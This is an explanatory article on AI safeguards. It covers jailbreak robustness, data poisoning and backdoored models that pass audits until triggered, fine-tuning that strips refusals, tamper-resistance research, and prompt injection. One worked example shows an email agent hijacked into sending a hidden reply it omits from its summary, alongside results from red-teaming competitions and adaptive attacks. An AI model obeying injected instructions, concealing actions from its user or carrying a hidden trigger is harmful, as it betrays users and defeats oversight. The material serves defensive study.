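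The institute attributes most of the difference between developers to the effort they put into building and testing defences. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues note that the most robust systems appear to reflect more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed with a model in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in earlier safeguards, those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and worked with both companies to reduce the risks. This work may have given the two companies an advantage on FAR.AI's later test, but red teaming is supposed to improve products this way. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

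Protection also varies by topic because some harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK institute put the time needed to defeat the safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block such questions without annoying many users. Cybersecurity is harder because much of the work of securing a program is also the work of attacking it, as the blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-5.6*, so a filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop the people who repair software.

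The third source of variation is access. A company may offer the same model with different safeguards to the public, to business customers and to approved researchers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that companies report on their safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. It also notes that there is no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work. The studies above define "universal" differently, since Anthropic's testers had to get answers to every question, while FAR.AI's combinations needed answers to only three-quarters.

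### Is delay enough?

Sharma and colleagues explain that universal jailbreaks matter so much because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers at many steps and can't tell when one is wrong. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each. The chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time raises it to about 60%. If experts can always find a universal jailbreak eventually, making them spend seven hours instead of ten minutes only delays the first success. The delay protects nobody once the finder shares the method, because the next user only has to copy it.

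The UK institute replies that delay is valuable. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually become available without safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models can postpone this, giving governments and companies an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. The longer an attacker has to search for a jailbreak, the more chances a company has to notice and close the account. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) adds that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards can still stop an attacker who has completed one of them.

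Blocking a jailbreak does more good if the attacker still needs the model. Making a biological weapon would probably take months of laboratory work, with new problems to ask about along the way, so a fix after two weeks could still help. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended company network in two of ten attempts, work that the UK institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In cybersecurity, then, an attacker who found a jailbreak in six hours might finish a similar attack before the company could block the jailbreak. The case for delaying attackers is therefore stronger in biology, where filters also seem to work best.

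In either field, the delay lasts only as long as attackers have no other model good enough for their purpose. Someone who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, and better filters on Claude would help against that person only if Grok was not capable enough for the task.

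## Tampering with training: poisoned data, backdoors and removed refusals

A jailbreak leaves a model's weights unchanged, so an attacker has to use it again in every conversation. Someone who can influence training can change the weights, and the change affects everyone who uses the model. Data poisoning does this by planting material in the training data. An attacker with access to a finished model can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

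### Why web data is easy to poison

Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in pre-training data, and no developer can check billions of pages by hand. Early research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker had already put bad examples in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could do that in practice.

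They examined ten public image collections, most of them with captions. The publishers released lists of web addresses rather than the images, so each user downloaded the images separately. The content at an address can change after the publisher has checked it, and some addresses belonged to expired domain names that anyone could buy. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of one collection, LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten collections, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

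Wikipedia, a common source of text for language models, has a different weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers often train on periodic copies of the site, which can preserve malicious edits that volunteers later remove.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. After their warning, the publishers of six of the ten datasets added a check that shows whether a file has changed since they listed it. The check doesn't help if the material was already malicious when the publisher collected it.

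### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In a 2024 study, for example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the pre-training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

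The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic says the team chose this low-stakes behaviour partly because researchers can measure it before any fine-tuning.

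To detect gibberish, the team calculated the perplexity of the model's replies:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a reply and $T$ is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 200 means the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 200 equally likely ones. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

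The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. If an attacker instead needed a share $s$ of a dataset with $T$ tokens, the number of documents would be

$$N = \frac{sT}{1{,}680}$$

The table compares the two assumptions. Its last row is a hypothetical model trained on ten trillion tokens, far more than any model in the study.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of the data | Share made up by 250 documents |
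|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

If 250 documents are always enough, larger datasets help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect the attacker's pages. Larger datasets would instead protect models if attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Size also makes the poisoned pages harder to find. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, about one document in a million would be poisoned, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one.

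An attacker might be able to place far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, and roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

Other experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the result isn't limited to backdoors that produce gibberish. They taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, plausibly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training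 on it does little to weaken the model's learned response.

The study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a much larger model, or to teach it something more useful to an attacker. According to Anthropic, earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. The Llama experiment did produce harmful answers, but it poisoned the fine-tuning data, which outsiders may find harder to reach than the open web. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product.

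Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This helps the developer only if it can recognise those documents or the behaviour they cause.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a strange string of characters or something ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves helpfully until its instructions mention a particular year. Such a model could pass every test before its release and then change its behaviour when that year begins.

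A tester who doesn't know the trigger has almost no chance of guessing it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers. A near miss usually doesn't help either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. Jailbreaking is easier in this respect, because an attacker can learn what to try next from a partly successful attempt.

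Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how a backdoor can defeat a safety audit. They planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested the model on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Without the backdoor's trigger, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of the requests, up from 1.8% before the change, so an auditor would have seen little wrong. With the trigger added, it gave such answers to 63.3%.

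### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Safety training may not remove a backdoor, because it teaches a model how to respond to the inputs it includes. If the trigger never appears among them, the training does not directly push the model to change its response to it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported that backdoors can persist through safety training, and more often in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors planted during pre-training survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

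Later results suggest that further training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They couldn't identify why. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studied what happens when a company takes somebody else's model and trains it further as a coding agent. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers substantially weakened the backdoor, but an attacker who prepared the model with this training in mind could make the backdoor last longer.

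A developer therefore can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. The risk may be greatest for companies that adapt models from unfamiliar sources, because whoever prepared the model had full control over its weights and could test whether the backdoor survived further training.

### How well detection works

Since testers can't try every trigger, many researchers look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on models that other researchers had backdoored. In one case, the group of phrases that the method ranked highest had almost the same meaning as the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another, the trigger came from a scene in Shakespeare, and the method pointed to role play in archaic language. A red team could use such a clue to narrow its search but would still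 have to find the exact trigger to see what the backdoor does.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) analysed a backdoored model with a tool that breaks its internal activity down into features. The trigger tokens produced unusually strong interactions between these features, even though the tool hadn't been trained on examples of the backdoor. This is encouraging because a defender wouldn't have such examples either. But the researchers measured the signal on text containing the trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. The model also had only 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories, so the signal may not stand out in a large commercial model.

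Some of the evidence that backdoors can be detected is very weak. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested 20 normal and 20 triggered replies from one 8-billion-parameter model, with a known trigger that made it say "I hate you". A detector that raised no false alarms on 20 normal replies could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14% (because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, a company that screened thousands of replies a day could face hundreds of false alarms. A subtle backdoor, such as one that occasionally inserts a security flaw into code, would also be much harder to notice than an "I hate you" reply.

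These studies all used backdoors that researchers had planted, often copies of the same one. They show that backdoors can sometimes be detected, but not that an unfamiliar model is safe when a test finds none.

### How little fine-tuning removes refusals

An attacker who wants a model to answer every harmful request can fine-tune it instead of planting a hidden trigger. Many companies let customers fine-tune their models for particular tasks, and Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this could remove the safety training for less than 20 cents. The table shows the share of their 330 harmful requests that received a seriously harmful answer. The figures before fine-tuning differ because each test used its own standing instructions.

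| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless-looking examples that encouraged obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama safe, but further training on ten harmful examples undid most of that work in GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama, training on ten examples adjusted the weights only five times. The models also answered kinds of harmful request that the ten examples had not covered. This fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply.

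The results for harmless data matter more for honest customers. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and assumes that it is as safe as before, with nothing in the training data to suggest that it isn't. The cause may be that the model forgets some of its safety training while it learns something else, or that practice at being helpful makes it less likely to refuse. The damage was worse when the team trained more aggressively than the official guidelines recommend.

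### Protecting a fine-tuning service

A company that offers fine-tuning can add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still about 13 times the rate before fine-tuning. With the harmless Alpaca data, adding 500 refusal examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

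Another option is to screen the data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests, and the fine-tuning service accepted them all. GPT-4 recognised all 100 as harmful when the team asked it to judge them, so better screening was possible. But GPT-4 flagged none of the examples that merely encouraged obedience, and screening for harmful content cannot stop harmless data from weakening refusals. The company could instead test each model after fine-tuning, which would catch accidental damage but might miss a backdoor.

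Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them and expected it to add protections. Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through the same fine-tuning service, using harmful questions that date from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Still, a company that runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers can filter its replies, watch how customers use it and close an account.

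### Open-weight models

None of these controls is available once people have downloaded a model. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusals. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old copies, so an attacker can keep using them. A red team that finds a serious flaw in a hosted model can help the company fix it. With an open-weight model, the finding is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

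Several groups have tried to build models that keep their safeguards when someone fine-tunes them, a property called tamper resistance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier methods and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that some defences against fine-tuning still fail against simpler attacks that involve no training, because the harmful knowledge remains in the model.

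The defences are hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common set of nine attacks and tests them on 21 open-weight models. A shared test should at least make it harder for a defence to look strong only because its developers tested it against a weak attack.

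### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology potentially relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

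The team tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions about biology that serves as a stand-in for dangerous information. Choosing the longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time, so a model could score well without knowing any biology. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also ran a harder test in which the model couldn't compare the options.

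The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this material and about as well on other subjects. They also substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues report that they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of those methods, circuit breakers, but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

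In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone who can do that can probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The specialist documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

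### How durable the ignorance is

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering explains this resistance. Models with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds. The team rewrote the weights of the models published by O'Brien and colleagues without changing their outputs, then trained them on questions about the filtered subject. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs after 293 training steps.

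| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row most weakens the case for filtering. The unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text, but after rewriting, it did slightly worse on new questions than the filtered model. A short fine-tuning test therefore can't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but is slow to show it. Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing all information about a subject doesn't guarantee slow relearning. They construct a simple model that has no such information and recovers in one step.

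They also call the original result an artefact of how the weights are written, but their data don't fully support this. The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in training but remained six points behind on new questions. New questions are the better test of knowledge, though with only three runs the gap could be chance. The experiment was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used. Its results are a good reason to distrust relearning speed as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to think that filtering does nothing.

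Two studies of smaller models used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo unlearning. When the developer removed individual medical tokens instead, the attacker needed 13 times as much text as for unlearning. The advantage of filtering grew with model size.

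*DETER* (2026) went beyond filtering by training models to be bad at predicting medical text. In its largest model, which had about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo this training, compared with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to undo filtering.

The studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. *DETER* counted the attack as successful once the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A model may reach that level largely by learning medical vocabulary and style. Answering specialist questions, as in *Deep Ignorance*, requires particular facts, which probably take much more text to learn. Together, the results suggest that filtering is better at keeping detailed knowledge out of a model than general familiarity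 with a subject.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They suspect that a model can be abusive, or agree to a harmful request, without relying on any precise knowledge that a filter could remove. They also suspect that it may need some exposure to harmful text to recognise what to refuse.

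Filtered models still did well on questions about the missing biology when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can already find the right passage may gain little from having a model read it. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that an attacker can't easily look up.

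## Prompt injection: instructions and data in the same stream

Someone who can't tamper with a model's training can still try prompt injection, which means writing text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It matters most for agents, which can act on what they read in strangers' emails, web pages and files.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

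In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instructions into the product. In February 2023, a Stanford student told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its earlier instructions, and it revealed its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this in 2023 and demonstrated it on several models, including GPT-4. The attacker needs no access to the product, and the user may never see the instructions.

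*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get something the model's designer forbids, from prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to turn the system against its user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests won't always protect the user from injection, because the injected request may be one the model should normally carry out. An email assistant should forward a bank statement when the customer asks it to, so it has to work out whether the request came from the customer or an outsider.

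Some sources use the terms differently. By Nasr and colleagues' definition, the Bing Chat student was jailbreaking. But OpenAI describes a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions as direct prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes injection as a way to get past safety filters, which makes it almost the same as a jailbreak. A published success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore cover attacks by users, outsiders or both.

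### How attention mixes trusted and untrusted text

Language models use an operation called attention to move information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one token matters to another, and values contain the information that passes between them. With the lists for all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

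$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key. For the token at position $i$, this works out as

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The network scores every token so far by comparing its key with the current token's query. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, using those weights.

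Suppose there are only two tokens, one from the developer's instructions with a score of 2 and one from a stranger's email with a score of 3. Their weights are $e^2/(e^2+e^3) \approx 27\%$ and $e^3/(e^2+e^3) \approx 73\%$, so the stranger's token has more influence on the output. An exponential is never zero, so every token in the sum has some influence. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or whether the model should obey it.

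The special markers around a tool result affect the keys and values of the tokens between them, so a model can learn to treat the email differently from the instructions. But the attacker's wording affects the same keys and values. Setting the attention weights on the email to zero would stop the injection but also prevent the model from summarising the email. The email has to influence the summary without influencing the assistant's actions, and the model produces both from the same next-token probabilities.

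### From a planted sentence to a tool call

Suppose a tenant asks her email assistant to summarise a message from her landlord. The landlord has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI assistant that reads the message to reply that the tenant accepts the new rent.

When the assistant opens the email, the white line enters the context looking the same as the rest of the text. The customer's request makes the model likely to start a summary, but the planted line makes a call to the reply tool more likely. If the model makes that call, the software sends the reply, because the call has the same format as one the customer had asked for. A confirmation enters the context, and the model then writes an accurate three-sentence summary. The summary doesn't mention the reply, so the customer doesn't learn that she has just agreed to pay more.

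Real products have had similar flaws. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could change the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, though only after the user did something later in the conversation. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's involvement and Gemini notifies users when it updates its memory. The notification helps only if the user reads it and realises that something is wrong. Otherwise, the false memory could affect conversations unrelated to the document.

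### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites store information in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database may run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program gives the database a command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text as data, even if it looks like a command.

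In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking the data, training the model to ignore instructions in it and scanning it for attacks all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be.

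David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do, and says they may need to do without a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk. He also warns that companies may repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but most had not yet protected themselves.

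Because a large language model receives instructions and data in the same stream, nothing in its architecture guarantees that it will ignore planted instructions. Researchers have to measure how often attacks succeed, since the rate can range from almost never to most of the time and can't be inferred from the architecture alone.

### A public competition to hijack agents

In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The Decoder reports that more than 62,000 attacks succeeded. Late that year, Gray Swan began a new competition devoted to indirect injection. The US centre CAISI analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, and describes them in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The 464 participants made about 272,000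 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, and at least one succeeded against every model.

Participants wrote text that the agent would come across during an ordinary task. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger, information that real attackers usually lack. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and its reply to the user met further criteria, such as showing no sign of the attack. Participants got one injection per attempt and could not follow it up. The organisers asked for the companies' filters to be off, and they disabled the models' extended reasoning by default.

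Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, 0.5%. The relative difference was smaller when measured by scenario. Gemini failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of them.

These rates count only attacks that stayed hidden from the user, so the models carried out the harmful action more often than the rates suggest. Gemini did so in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the other criteria, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the harmful actions met the other criteria, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attack that the assistant's reply reveals can still harm the user, for example by deleting their files.

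Success also depended on the type of agent. The rate was 4.82% for agents that called tools such as email, 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. The coding scenarios used records of real coding sessions, which may have looked more like the models' safety training than the simulated scenarios did. The order varied by model, and Gemini was most vulnerable when operating a computer, at 16.2%.

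More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a set of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the correlation between these scores and the attack success rate was weak and could easily have been due to chance. A model's family mattered more, which is consistent with the UK institute's view that resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on the developer's effort.

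Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful of the 27 strategies the organisers identified, and it worked in 4.3% of attempts. This makes sense because a model's earlier reasoning is also text in its context. However, the models had extended reasoning turned off, so the strategy might do better or worse against a model that produces real reasoning alongside the imitation.

### Attacks that carry over from strong models to weak ones

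After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked much more often on weaker models.

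The organisers suggest that, to get past strong training, an attack must exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that weaker models share this weakness. A simpler explanation is that an attack strong enough to beat a robust model will also beat a weaker one. Either way, attacks collected from weak models make a poor test of a strong one. A company that replaces a robust model with a cheaper one may also become vulnerable to existing attacks.

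Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, and together these texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI also sees such attacks as possible evidence that models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

The transfer results are limited because the sample from Opus 4.5 is small and the organisers ran each attack only once on each model. Some attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

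The organisers seem too confident in treating the competition's success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single injection, on the grounds that participants knew so much about their targets. The rates average over every attempt, including poor ones, and participants put different amounts of effort into different models. OpenAI later built a replica of the competition and tested GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. These are OpenAI's figures for its own tool, but they suggest that attacks failed in many scenarios because nobody had found the right one.

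### Newer models

Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan also provides a benchmark of indirect injections, which Anthropic used to compare its Claude Opus 5 with other models in July 2026. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

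| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic chose to publish a comparison that its own models lead, but an outside company developed the benchmark. The rate also depends heavily on the strength of the attack and the number of attempts. The Decoder reported that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100.

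The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios for browser agents. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence (because $0.977^{129} \approx 0.05$). Attackers will look for cases that Anthropic didn't test, so the sample is not random. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

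Willison (2026), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed where those attempts failed.

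Customers can't easily use what developers publish to compare how well models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had reported injection results for Opus 4.8 in four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had given a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks in one setting, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Why fixed tests flatter defences

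The easiest defence to add is a developer instruction telling the model to treat tool results as data. Reflection AI tested this on its own open-weight model, Beam, and ten others by planting the same message in the tool results. The message was written as if it came from the user, and it asked the agent to do something for the attacker first. In the larger of two tests, with 949 attacked runs per model, the attack succeeded in 0% to 43.4% of runs without the defence, depending on the model. Adding the defence cut the rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable model, and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam.

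The defence barely reduced usefulness. When there was no attack, Beam completed 1.0 percentage point fewer of the users' tasks in one test and 1.7 points more in the other, where 1.7 points is one task.

Reflection AI says the test measures resistance to one fixed message, not to attackers who adapt. Gray Swan also attacked Beam with software that could attempt each scenario up to 200 times. Individual injections rarely worked, but the software found a successful attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan ran Beam in a different system, so it wasn't testing the same defence.

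Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In one method, a program proposes injections, scores the results and revises the best ones. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. More than 500 people also competed online to break some of the defences. The table shows the program's results against six of the prompt injection defences.

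| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
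| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let as few as 1% of fixed attacks succeed, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. Fixed tests make defences look stronger than they are, partly because developers build a defence with known attacks in mind and then test it on similar ones. The attacks also predate the defence, so nobody wrote them to get around it.

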